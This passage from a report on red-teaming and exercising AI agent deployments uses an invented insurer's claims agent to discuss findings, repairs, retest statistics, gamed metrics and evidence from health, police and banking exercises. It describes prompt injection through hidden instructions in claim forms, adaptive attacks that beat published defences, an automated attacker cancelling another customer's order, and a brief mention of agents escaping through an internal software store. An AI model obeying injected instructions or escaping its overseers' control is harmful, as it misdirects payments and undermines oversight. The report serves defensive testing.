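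| Payments continue after a stop | Trust gap: tools and permissions | Payments left for 45 minutes after the engineer pressed the button, because a scheduled job had its own key | About £32,000 if the agent is paying every claim twice | Certain whenever payments are in the queue |
| Handlers miss overpayments | Trust gap: people | Handlers caught 11 of 20 seeded overpayments among 200 outputs | About £100,000 a day if every payment is 10% too high | Unknown: few customers report an overpayment |
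| Urgent payments stop when the cloud fails | Resilience gap: supplier | Without the agent and the old claims screen, urgent payments took nine hours to resume | Five hours beyond the tolerance | Low in any one month, but a large cloud region failed for over 14 hours in 2025 |
| Agent repeats manual payments | Resilience gap: plan | After reconnection in the test copy, the agent paid 10 of 50 hand-settled claims again | £120,000 after a two-day outage | High after any long outage, since nobody has the job of entering manual payments |

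The second part says who will do what.

| Finding | First repair | Owner | Deadline | Retest that closes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent obeys hidden instructions | New instructions and a filter | Security specialist | 15 January | At most 6 of 200 fresh attacks succeed, and the agent settles at least 196 of 200 valid claims correctly |
| Payments continue after a stop | Cancel the job's key together with the agent's | Engineer | 18 December | In two unannounced drills, no payment leaves more than five minutes after the stop |
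| Handlers miss overpayments | Show the policy's excess and the expected payment beside each claim | Head of claims | 29 January | Handlers catch at least 80 of 100 new seeded errors and reject at most 5% of correct payments |
| Urgent payments stop when the cloud fails | Move the claims screen to another cloud | Head of IT | 31 March | With the agent's cloud blocked, the night shift resumes urgent payments within four hours |
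| Agent repeats manual payments | Staff enter manual payments before the agent reconnects | Head of claims | 15 January | The agent repeats none of 100 new hand-settled claims |

Many problems have more than one cause. The 45 minutes of payments could also be classed as a fault in the plan, because nobody had put the scheduled job on the shutdown list. The insurer files each finding under the cause it will fix first, which usually determines who should be responsible for the finding.

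Where possible, the insurer bases the pass marks on its tolerances. If the agent repeats none of 100 hand-settled claims, the insurer can rule out a rate much above 3%. After a two-day outage, a 3% rate across 2,000 manual payments would mean 60 repeated claims, or about £18,000, well within the £100,000 tolerance.

The first pass mark includes valid claims because an agent that refused everything would resist every attack. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), an account of how the company trains an automated attacker, acknowledges that a model can appear safer by refusing more requests or becoming less capable.

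### Choosing a repair

Some repairs make a failure less likely, while others limit the damage when it happens anyway.

| Repair | Example at the insurer | Effect | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining or instructions | Tell the agent to ignore requests inside claim forms | Lowers the chance of failure | The agent may not comply, and only the provider can retrain a rented model |
| Filter | Scan forms for hidden instructions | Lowers the chance | It misses some attacks and blocks some honest customers |
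| Narrower permissions | Cut the payment limit from £2,000 to £500 | Limits the damage | Handlers get more work |
| Changed process | Hold payments to new bank accounts for a day | Limits the damage, if somebody checks during the delay | Some customers wait |
| Withdrawing the use | Stop the agent settling storm claims | Removes the risk for those claims | The insurer loses the benefit |

A narrower permission can also eliminate one kind of failure. If the payment system accepts only accounts that customers registered earlier, no hidden instruction can make the agent pay a different one. The payment system has to enforce this rule, because the agent might not follow a rule that exists only in its instructions.

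Written instructions can still prevent many mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a new model, describes tests of agents on office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. The agents were run with and without a written policy on when to stop and ask the user for approval. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. The newer GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 6.8% without the policy and 4.3% with it, so giving the older model the policy helped nearly as much as upgrading to the newer model. The policy did not reduce data leaks by Astra, which occurred at about the same rate without it (4.3%) and with it (4.5%). The test measured mistakes in difficult tasks, so it is weak evidence about what a fraudster could achieve.

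A repair that requires human approval leaves part of the problem to the person approving. The insurer's handlers caught only 11 of 20 overpayments, so the insurer should not count their approval as a complete repair for any fault.

### Whether technical repairs hold

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted their attacks to how each defence responded. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. Some of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its provider's rules. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

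For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work. Their automated attackers proposed an input, scored the result, kept the most promising attempts and tried again. The researchers checked the successes by hand. They also held a competition with more than 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges.

| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
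|---|---|---|
| Extra or rewritten instructions | 3 | Above 95% against all three |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Filters that flag suspicious text | 4 | Above 90% against three, 71% against the other |
| Hidden checks that the attacker is not supposed to know about | 2 | 95% against one when the attacker knew its design, and the other failed every time |

Adaptive attacks succeeded far more often than fixed ones. One model trained to resist prompt injection let through 2% of a standard set of attacks and 96% of the adaptive ones. In the competition, participants beat every challenge. The researchers compared automated search with the human participants on a subset of the challenges. The search succeeded 69% of the time, and the participants, taken together, succeeded every time.

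Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether the defences could be broken at all, so these rates do not predict how often a fraudster would beat the insurer's filter. They gave their attackers generous computing power, and those attacking the filters could see each filter's confidence score. They also used different tests for different defences, so the rates in the table cannot be used to rank the defences. The researchers still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, who may be most of those the insurer faces.

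Models have since become much harder to attack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports a test in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. The share of attempts that succeeded fell by 92%, from 7.03% against Opus 4.8 to 0.56% against Opus 5. The number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded fell by only 43%, from 23 to 13, and this figure matters more when the attacker is a persistent fraudster. The number of scenarios fell to 4 when Anthropic added filters that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

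The test is harsher than real life in one way, because real attackers seldom get to practise on the exact scenario, and repeated attempts may give them away. It is also more lenient in one way, because the attacker had trained against earlier models, and one trained against Opus 5 itself might have done better.

OpenAI reports similar progress. On 1,810 attacks collected by the security company Gray Swan, the estimated chance that an attacker would succeed within 15 attempts was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra. People wrote these attacks before Astra's release, so they do not show what someone working directly on Astra could do.

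Attackers have improved too. On scenarios copied from an earlier public competition, GPT-Red found a successful attack on the older model GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, while human testers did so in 13%. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. One class of attack discovered by GPT-Red's predecessor worked at least 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. However, after practising on a simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals against a live vending machine agent in OpenAI's office, including cancelling another customer's order. A determined fraudster might also practise on a simulation first.

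*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern in jailbreaks. It tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests, and counted a success only if at least four of five AI judges agreed. Fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked any more, and most of the remaining successes came from adaptive attacks.

The insurer should therefore use the best model and filter it can get, but set the agent's payment limit as if some attacks will succeed.

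### A retest with old and new attacks

Suppose the security specialist rewrites the agent's instructions, adds a filter, and sends the same 200 forged forms again. Before the repair 30 succeeded (15%), and now only 4 do (2%). That would meet the pass mark of no more than six, but the retest doesn't allow old attacks. Another tester writes 200 new forms, and 22 of those succeed (11%).

The first comparison, 30 against 4, shows that the repair stops attacks the specialist studied when she built the filter. A fraudster will write new ones, so to measure improvement the insurer has to compare how each version of the agent handles attacks that nobody used to build it. That comparison is 30 out of 200 against 22 out of 200.

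That is a fall of four percentage points. The 95% interval runs from a rise of about 3 points to a fall of about 11, so the repair may have done nothing. The testers would need about 1,100 attempts on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 15% to 11%.

The comparison is also fair only if the new forms are as hard to resist as the old ones, so both testers should have the same skills, time and knowledge of the agent. To check this, the insurer can keep a copy of the old version and send it the new forms too. If 44 of them succeed against the old version, the second tester was better than the first, and the repair halved the success rate. This check works only if the second tester did not practise on the repaired agent, since attacks tailored to that version may fail on the old one just because they weren't designed for it.

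The difference between 2% and 11% matters for the £100,000 tolerance. If each form has an independent chance of working, a fraudster has to send this many to use it up:

| Success rate | Forms needed at a £2,000 limit | Forms needed at a £500 limit |
|---|---|---|
| 15%, before the repair | 333 | 1,333 |
| 11%, on fresh attacks | 455 | 1,818 |
| 2%, on the original attacks | 2,500 | 10,000 |

Managers who looked only at the original attacks would believe that the repair had multiplied the work of committing the fraud by more than seven, when it may have added about a third. Cutting the limit to £500 quadruples the work whatever the success rate, but handlers then have to release every payment above that themselves, as they do at the middle level of the containment plan.

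The finding stays open, and the insurer lowers the limit in the meantime. The specialist will now study the 22 successful forms to improve the filter, so the next retest needs another fresh set. The old forms are still useful for checking that a later change has not undone the repair. OpenAI both reruns attacks from earlier testing periods and carries out new rounds. In its fixed jailbreak tests, half the prompts come from an attacker that OpenAI did not use in training.

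### Repeating tests after a change

A retest applies only to the version of the deployment that was tested. A newer model is usually better, but it can be worse in some respects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that the model was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agent settings, including against prompt injection, although added safeguards closed the gap. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports similar or better results than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but in tests of agents the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. An insurer that upgraded because one score improved could miss a decline in another.

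Smaller changes can matter as much. A new sentence in the agent's instructions, such as "settle claims without bothering customers", may stop the agent from asking about a suspicious invoice. Adding a tool that reads garages' websites gives strangers a new way to reach the agent. Raising the payment limit to £5,000 doesn't change the attack success rate, but 20 wrong payments, instead of 50, would then use up the tolerance.

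The insurer cannot repeat every exercise after every change, but it can rerun the old attacks and its 100 fixed test claims overnight. It can also commission fresh attacks before a new model, a new tool or a higher limit goes live. If a change affects a condition listed in the register, the owner reopens the finding and keeps it open until the retest passes. For example, the insurer needs to repeat the drill for cancelling the agent's keys whenever an engineer adds a scheduled job.

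### Measures to track, and how people game them

Suppose the register grows to 20 findings in a year. Their owners have marked 16 as done, but only 9 have passed a retest. The insurer can report that it has closed 80% of its findings or that it has closed and verified 45%. Only the second figure gives any evidence of whether the repairs work, though it can also be manipulated.

| Measure | How someone could game it | Safeguard |
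|---|---|---|
| Share of findings closed and verified | Split an easy finding into five, or agree on a weak retest | Someone other than the owner sets and runs the retest, and managers see the most harmful open findings by name |
| Repeat findings | Give an old problem a new name, or stop testing for it | Compare causes and failed assumptions, and keep running the old tests |
| Time to stop | Start the clock at the order and end it when the engineer presses the button | Measure from the first sign to the last payment, using the payment system's records |
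| Time to recover | Choose a quiet day and the best staff, or loosen the definition of "restored" | Fix the definition in advance, and draw the date and shift at random |

Automated testers can also game a score. Nasr and colleagues found that one of their attackers learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, so the higher score was weak evidence about the defence. They recommend reading samples of what the attacker does instead of relying on a single number. The insurer's risk committee can likewise pick two closed findings each quarter and ask to see the retest evidence.

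The measures also depend on how thoroughly the insurer tests. If it halves its testing hours, it will probably record fewer findings and fewer repeats. Each quarterly figure should therefore appear next to the number of exercises, the hours testers spent and the share of tests that were new. Three repeat findings in a quarter with 200 hours of testing may be a better result than none in a quarter with 20 hours.

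## Whether exercises improve resilience

Suppose the invented insurer has repaired the scheduled job that kept sending payments after a stop. In the latest drill, payments end three minutes after the engineer presses the button instead of 45. Managers may conclude that the exercises have made the company more resilient, but that conclusion runs together four claims:

- Exercises find problems.
- The people who take part learn from them.
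- Organisations change their plans and systems as a result.
- Real incidents then become rarer or less harmful.

An exercise may reveal a weakness that nobody fixes, and a fix may not help in the next incident. For example, an engineer may learn about a job whose key should be cancelled, but leave the company before anyone cancels it. Even if she does cancel the key, the next incident may be a cloud failure in which nobody needs to stop an AI agent.

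| Claim | Evidence from AI deployments, 2025–2026 | Evidence from older kinds of exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises find problems | Strong | Strong |
| Participants learn | Very weak: a few small pilots | Moderate just after an exercise, weak later |
| Plans and systems change | Moderate for AI companies' models, weak for deployers | Mixed: some organisations act on findings and others do not |
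| Incidents become rarer or less harmful | Apparently none | Weak: mostly responders' own accounts |

A single exercise can prove that exercises find problems, because a fault such as a duplicate payment is easy to see. To show that exercises make incidents less harmful, researchers need to know what would have happened without the exercises, and they seldom have a suitable comparison.

### AI deployments

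Most of the AI research from 2025 and 2026 only identifies problems. The two-week attack on six agents, the public attack competitions and the studies of simulated errors all found failures that an owner would want to know about, but none checked whether a deployer later used the results or suffered fewer losses.

Apart from small pilots such as AgentBnB, there is little evidence on whether participants learn from the exercises. There is better evidence that AI companies change their models in response to what the exercises find. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks that its automated attacker had found. Deployers have published much less about what they changed.

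*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) is a research agenda that draws on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. It describes current responses to AI incidents as fragmented and sometimes improvised, and says playbooks "should be validated through empirical studies and operational exercises before broad adoption". An exercise can show that staff are able to follow a playbook at 3 a.m., but showing that the playbook reduces the damage requires a study with a comparison group.

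Those leaders and experts ranked incident-response playbooks third for cost-effectiveness, just behind specifications for high-quality red-teaming. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming, and Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and workshop. The paper discloses this, and RAND, the research organisation where several other authors work, had independent reviewers look for signs of bias. The conflict is a reason to be cautious about the ranking, but less so about the call for validation, because validation could also show that a product doesn't work.

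AI companies may need stronger reasons to fix known problems more than they need to find new ones. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, judges that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. It argues that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to use them. OpenAI, for example, had seen its agents misuse an internal software store weeks before they escaped through it.

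### Health emergencies

Hospitals and emergency services have rehearsed disasters for decades, and researchers have reviewed the results several times. This evidence is indirect for AI deployments, since a crowded emergency department differs from a faulty claims agent. But in both cases, people must make quick decisions, follow a plan they rarely use and work with other organisations.

A 2017 review led by Elena Skryabina, a researcher at Public Health England, covered 86 studies. Participants generally knew more about emergency plans after an exercise and felt more competent and confident. Organisations most often benefited by finding gaps in their plans. Only a few studies reported any long-term effect on people's work or on the response to a real emergency, so it was unclear whether the improvements lasted.

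The evidence for the most ambitious exercises is no better. *Use of Simulation in Full-Scale Exercises for Response to Disasters* (Pek, Quah and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 20 studies of exercises in which several organisations sent people and equipment to a simulated disaster. It sorted the studies' measurements using Kirkpatrick's model, which separates participants' reactions, learning, later behaviour at work and the final results. Some studies measured more than one of these.

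| What the study measured | Studies out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Participants' reactions | 7 |
| Learning | 15 |
| Behaviour in a real incident | 1 |
| Results for patients | 1 (the same study) |

Fifteen studies measured more than participants' opinions, but "learning" here includes whether teams followed their protocols or sorted casualties correctly during the exercise. Those scores show how well people performed on the day. Showing that they improved requires measurements from both before and after the exercise, which only two studies had. Only one study examined a real incident, a school shooting in Colorado six months after an exercise. It recorded how quickly responders worked and how many patients died, but we can't tell from a single incident how they would have done without the practice.

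Ledbury, Glasgow and Tallach (2022) looked for randomised trials among the 22 papers reviewed in *Learning From Simulating Mass Casualty Events* and found none. Every study was observational, meaning that the researchers did not decide who would take part in an exercise. Thirteen papers (59%) reported changes that an organisation had made or intended to make in response to the lessons, and nine reported none. Some of those nine may have left out changes that were made, but Ledbury and colleagues concluded that organisers often treat the exercise itself as the end point.

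According to the same review, people who only pretend to fetch a key during an exercise may not discover that they don't know where it is. A test of a stop button can miss problems in the same way if staff only simulate the steps.

Recent work has not filled the gap. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) calls the effect of exercises on real emergencies "an underdeveloped area of research". Ten of the 15 studies it reviewed each described a single exercise. *From Preparedness to Documented Operational Readiness*, a 2026 study of European health preparedness, sorted 21 observations about exercises and learning by the kind of evidence behind them. Seven rested on completed exercises and one on a real event.

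### Manchester, 2017

Manchester's health services held two exercises in March 2017. Exercise Elsa was a tabletop discussion for 108 people, mainly commanders. A week later, in Exercise Socrates, ambulance and hospital staff responded in real time to a simulated bombing and shooting with 187 casualties. On 22 May, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena.

*The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 86 health workers who had responded to terrorist attacks, 79 of whom had responded in Manchester, and interviews with 21. The 36 who had attended a recent exercise rated their own training higher than the other 50 did, with an average of 3.61 compared with 3.06. But they did not rate their performance during the response significantly higher, and similar shares of the two groups had been clear about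 their main role (92% and 90%). The difference in training was the only significant one among 18 such comparisons, but it is unlikely to have arisen just from making that many (*p* = 0.001).

When asked directly, 24 of the 28 Socrates participants (86%) said the exercise had made a difference to their ability to respond, compared with 5 of the 13 participants (38%) in Elsa, the tabletop exercise. This is weak evidence that live practice works better than discussion, because the numbers are small, eight people attended both exercises, and the tabletop was mainly for commanders.

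Interviewees made more specific claims. One had kept operating theatre space free for head injuries because of what they learned in the exercise, and believed this saved lives. Staff had also fixed a problem with blood supplies. The exercises had tested a new plan for distributing casualties among hospitals. Another interviewee said the health services would not have risked using it that night without the confidence they gained from Socrates.

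Skryabina and colleagues overstate their findings when they call them "strong objective evidence" that exercises improved the response, because the respondents volunteered for the survey and judged their own work. But the comparison between the two groups may understate the benefit. Staff who had missed the exercises said they relied on colleagues who had attended, and everyone worked under the plan that the exercises had tested. If exercises help a whole hospital, comparing individuals within it will miss much of the effect.

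The police had also rehearsed for an attack in May 2016, when Exercise Winchester Accord simulated one at a Manchester shopping centre. Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’* reported the public inquiry's finding that the exercise overwhelmed the force duty officer, the inspector who took charge of the police response. A year later, 26 minutes after the Manchester Arena bomb exploded, the duty officer was struggling to do several jobs at once and callers could hardly reach him. He told the inquiry that he had not been overwhelmed, but its chairman disagreed. The Independent's *Manchester Arena inquiry* reported that firefighters arrived an hour and a half late in the simulation and took more than two hours to reach the arena after the bombing.

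The inquiry into the Manchester Arena bombing found that, by 2017, Greater Manchester Police knew an attack could overburden its duty officer but had not taken adequate steps to prevent this overload (Police Professional's *Chief constable apologises ‘unreservedly’ for ‘inadequate’ response to Manchester Arena bombing*). In a 2022 statement, the force admitted that it "did not act upon learning from previous exercises".

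Hospitals and police do different work, so comparing them is not a controlled experiment. But lack of time cannot explain the difference in their results, because the hospitals made changes within two months and the police had a year. The police exercise identified the right problem but did not prevent anything. The insurer would be in the same position if its register recorded that the night engineer had no deputy and nobody appointed one.

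### Breach costs and well-run companies

IBM's yearly reports on the cost of data breaches have linked tested response plans to lower costs, and firms in the cyber insurance business have published similar comparisons. These publishers have a commercial interest in the result, since IBM sells help with incident response and the insurance firms often sell advice on it. More importantly, well-run companies hold more exercises and also do many other things that prevent or limit breaches, so the exercises may not be what lowers the costs.

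An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Take 100 well-run companies, 10% of which have a serious incident each year, and 100 badly run ones, 30% of which do. Suppose that exercises have no effect, and that 80 of the well-run companies hold them but only 20 of the badly run ones do.

| | Well-run companies | Badly run companies | Serious incidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold exercises | 80, with 8 incidents | 20, with 6 incidents | 14 in 100 |
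| Hold none | 20, with 2 incidents | 80, with 24 incidents | 26 in 100 |

The companies that hold exercises have little more than half as many incidents as those that don't, even though the exercises had no effect. Researchers can adjust for size, industry and security budget, but they cannot easily measure whether managers listen to engineers. An insurer could use the comparison to decide which customers to charge less, but a company cannot use it to predict whether its next exercise will save money.

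### The UK's cyber tests of banks

In the UK's CBEST programme, hired testers imitate real attackers and try to break into the live systems of major banks, insurers and other financial firms. Regulators require the most important firms to undergo these tests. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* contrasts them with the United States, where regulators encourage tabletop exercises. If demanding tests reliably made organisations secure, the effect should be visible in the firms CBEST tests.

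The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 assessments, in which testers recorded 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per assessment. Many exploited basic weaknesses. Some firms had not installed security updates. Staff kept passwords in spreadsheets or open shared folders, and some helpdesks did little or nothing to verify callers' identities. Poorly adjusted alarms missed the early stages of attacks.

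Similar weaknesses had appeared before. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023) stressed basic security "again" and called weaknesses in corporate networks a recurring issue. The Bank's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024) repeated the emphasis on basic security.

One explanation is that testing does not lead firms to fix their basic security practices. A firm changes the passwords that testers found in a spreadsheet, but its staff keep storing passwords that way. The 2025 summary gives this some support. It warns that "tactical fixes alone are insufficient" and that quick repairs often leave the underlying weakness in place. It advises firms to check that each repair works and reduces their exposure.

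Alternatively, the tests may keep revealing weaknesses because the firms and their attackers keep changing. A bank that passed every check last year may since have bought a company, moved data to a new cloud service or hired 500 people. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises UK banks and insurers, describes an "ever-changing cyber threat landscape". Skilled testers with enough time will also nearly always find something. There is no count of failed attempts to compare with the 469 successes. The 2023 summary also mentioned defensive successes, such as passwords that resisted cracking and staff who promptly reported simulated phishing messages.

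Changing technology can explain why testers find new weaknesses, but it does not easily explain why they find passwords in spreadsheets, so testing alone probably does not fix basic habits. The published results cannot confirm this, because each summary combines findings from whichever firms took part in that cycle. Firms that repaired everything after 2023 may not appear in the 2025 results. The regulators could answer much of this question by publishing, without naming firms, how often a weakness found in a firm's previous test turned up again in its next one. Even that figure would not show how secure the same firms would have been without any tests.

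### How exercises can do harm

An exercise can make people more confident without making them more capable. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* reports that after a pandemic tabletop, more than 85% of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that they were better prepared for a future health emergency. The evaluation measured only their opinions, which may have been right. In the 2025 bank tests, firms rated their own ability to gather and use information about attackers, and on average they rated themselves above their targets in all four areas. At the invented insurer, a tabletop that went smoothly could lead managers to raise the agent's payment limit, leaving the company more exposed than if it had held no exercise.

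Organisations also tend to rehearse the last incident. Manchester benefited partly because Socrates closely matched the real attack, with a suicide bombing and casualty numbers that one responder called very similar. A flood or a cyberattack would have tested different skills. If the insurer practises double payments every quarter, its staff will learn to spot them quickly but may overlook a fault that wrongly refuses one claim in 50. At least half of its drills should therefore use a scenario that nobody has rehearsed.

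Exercises can also concentrate knowledge in too few people. Skryabina and colleagues found that the Manchester response relied too heavily on experienced staff who had recently attended exercises. To avoid this, the insurer can draw participants at random from each shift and occasionally exclude its most knowledgeable engineer.

Finally, exercises take time and attention. The full-scale exercises that Pek and colleagues reviewed involved between 102 and 990 people in the studies that gave a number, and follow-up work takes more time. If the insurer's exercises produce 20 findings a quarter and its staff can repair 12, it will have 32 open findings after a year. A fifth exercise would lengthen the list without making anyone safer, so the insurer should spend that time on repairs.

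Simpler exercises leave more time for repairs. Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues (2025) found in *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)* that simple simulations can produce many of the same learning benefits as full-scale drills. Socrates used ETS. The insurer's equivalent might be an hour with a test copy of the agent instead of a whole day with every department.

### A trial that would test the claim

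Researchers could measure the effect of exercises by randomly assigning when organisations start them. Half of the volunteer organisations would begin a programme of exercises and repairs now, and the other half a year later. With random assignment, only chance would put more well-run companies in one group than the other. The delay makes recruitment easier because everyone eventually gets the programme. The trial should assign whole organisations rather than individual staff, because people who attend an exercise can help colleagues who did not, as happened in Manchester.

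Before the second group starts, both groups face an unannounced drill. One executive at each organisation agrees to it in advance, and staff know only that it will happen within a certain period. Outside observers record how long each organisation takes to stop the agent and get a fallback working, without knowing which group it is in. The scenario differs from those in the exercises. Some drills begin with a harmless oddity, and stopping the agent needlessly counts against the organisation.

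Neither group has a drill at the start, because a drill is itself an exercise and would train the comparison group. To test whether the benefit fades, researchers can give half of each group the drill three months after the programme and the other half eleven months after it.

The number of organisations the trial needs depends on what it measures. For serious incidents, the number per group is approximately

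*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of organisations that have a serious incident within a year, without and with exercises. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For a fall from 20% to 10%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01, or 196.

For drill times, the formula is *n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² ÷ *d*², where *s* is the standard deviation, which measures how much times vary between organisations, and *d* is the improvement to detect. The invented insurer took 100 minutes from the first sign of trouble to the last payment. Suppose that time is average, the standard deviation is 40 minutes and exercises save 30 minutes.

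| Outcome | Change to detect | Organisations needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| A serious incident within a year | From 20% to 10% | About 200 |
| A serious incident within a year | From 20% to 15% | About 900 |
| A serious incident within a year | From 5% to 2.5% | About 900 |
| Time to stop the agent | From 100 to 70 minutes | About 28 |

A study that compares serious incidents needs many organisations because most will not have one. If the incident rate were 20% in one group and 10% in the other, researchers would expect 40 and 20 affected organisations with 200 in each group. With 28 in each, they would expect about six and three, a difference that chance could easily produce. A study that uses drills needs fewer organisations because it gets a response time from every one.

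Some organisations would not follow the plan. Suppose a quarter of the first group never holds its exercises, and a quarter of the second holds some early. To keep the comparison fair, researchers must still analyse every organisation in the group it was assigned to. The expected saving then shrinks from 30 minutes to 15, so the trial needs four times as many organisations, about 112 per group.

If 50 participants rent the same model and its provider fails, their results are not 50 independent pieces of evidence. Researchers should divide each provider's customers evenly between the groups, so that an outage does not affect one group more, and recruit more organisations than the formula gives.

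Better detection could also make exercises look harmful. Suppose exercises reduce the true rate of serious incidents from 20% to 15%, but organisations that hold them notice 80% of their incidents while the others notice only 50%. The recorded rates would be 12% with exercises and 10% without. The trial should therefore count harm that can be measured even if staff don't notice it, such as customers who waited too long for a payment.

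A trial that measured drill times would be much cheaper, but organisations that stop a system faster in a drill may not lose less in a real incident. Researchers could check this by following the organisations for several years and comparing their drill times with how long they took to stop the system and recover in real incidents. The airport study made a similar comparison between screeners' scores on projected and smuggled items.

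## What changes when no regulator takes part

In a trial like that, outsiders would design and time the drill, whereas in a self-run test the hypothetical insurer writes the scenario, takes part in it and decides whether it has passed.

### The case for testing alone

People admit more when their employer cannot be fined for what they say. If a regulator had been in the room, a lawyer would probably have told the insurer's handlers beforehand what not to say.

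Failing a test also does less damage when the result stays private. Judge points out in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing* that bank regulators hesitate to run any public test that might reveal bad news unless they can contain the fallout. The insurer can simulate a disaster it expects to handle badly without losing customers over it.

In *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, Barr (2025), a Federal Reserve governor, argues that the Fed should stop using stress test results to set each large bank's capital requirement. He thinks the tests would be more informative without that link. He describes banks that bought short-term hedges against a deep recession much like the one in the test. The hedges cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars, but they would have become too expensive to maintain in a real downturn. A company that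 gains nothing from a good score has less reason to manipulate its results in this way.

Self-run tests are also faster and fit the company better. The insurer can repeat a test within days of a model update, whereas the Bank of England will take more than a year to publish findings from its 2026 test. The insurer's testers can work from the real list of keys and scheduled jobs, which it would be reluctant to give to outsiders. They can also check things that matter only to the insurer, such as whether the agent and the emergency claims screen run on the same cloud.

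### The case against

A company that sets its own test can make it easy. The insurer might stage a one-hour outage on a quiet morning and truthfully announce that it coped. Keeping the exercise private does not guarantee an honest test either. Van Loo, in *Stress Testing Governance* (2022), argues that government agencies without outside oversight often design tests that hide their failures, which protects their reputations but makes change less likely.

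The company can also withhold a bad result. Suppose half of all companies are resilient and pass an exercise 90% of the time, while the other half are fragile and pass 30% of the time. If every company runs one exercise and publishes the result, a company that passes has a 75% chance of being resilient (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3)). Now let each company run five independent exercises and publish only its best result. Nearly all the resilient companies can report a pass, but so can 83% of the fragile ones (1 − 0.7⁵). The chance that a company reporting a pass is resilient drops to 55%, barely above the 50% for all companies, so an outsider learns almost nothing from the announcement.

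Even an honest company cannot see failures that it shares with others. For example, ten insurers with the same main provider might each need to process 3,400 claims a day and all choose the same standby provider, which can take on 10,000 extra claims a day. Each insurer would test the switch alone and find that it works. If the main provider failed, all ten would switch at once, and the standby provider could handle fewer than a third of their 34,000 claims.

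### Banks before the 2008 crisis

Banks had been stress testing themselves for years when the financial crisis began, but most of their tests were too mild. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision* (2009) found that the scenarios banks called severe typically produced losses of no more than three months' earnings. Risk managers often struggled to get more extreme scenarios approved because boards and senior managers considered them implausible.

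At some banks the risk department ran the tests alone, and the business departments did not believe the results. Traders stayed optimistic about securities backed by risky US mortgages while, in some cases, their own bank's lenders were cutting back on such loans. Some heavily exposed banks did comparatively well, and their senior managers had taken an active interest in the tests and used the results in their decisions.

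In *Why banks failed the stress test*, Haldane (2009), then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, describes a meeting some years before the crisis. Officials asked a group of firms which stresses they routinely tested, and the answers were very modest. One banker there said that staff had no incentive to run a severe test and show it to management. If such a shock came, they would very likely lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the government would have to rescue the bank anyway.

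Haldane also blamed "disaster myopia", the tendency to discount rare disasters as memories of the last one fade. UK rules asked banks to simulate a stress that occurs once in 25 years. In the 25 years before 2007, the economy shrank by 1.4% in its worst year. In records going back to 1857, the average once-in-25-years contraction was 3.8%. A company that bases its worst case on its AI agent's first two years of use has far less history to draw on.

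The banker's remark is a single anecdote, but the Basel Committee's findings about senior managers, which drew on questionnaires and workshops with the industry, are consistent with it. An AI deployer could easily recreate the problem. If the insurer pays its head of claims a bonus for every claim the agent settles, she loses money when a test leads to a lower payment limit. The board's risk committee should therefore choose the scenario, and the insurer should reward testers for the problems they find.

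International rules required many of these bank tests, though, and Haldane concluded that banks were using them to "manage regulation" instead of risk. When officials later asked banks to test a common scenario, some replied that a new test would take months. Banks may have had a reason to produce reassuring paperwork because the tests were legally required but received little scrutiny.

Regulators can also write bad tests. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) studied the official test that set capital requirements for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giants of US mortgage finance. The regulator never updated its model of mortgage losses while the rule was in force, and the fall in house prices in its scenario was too small. The test greatly underestimated the losses that followed.

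### The US tests of 2009

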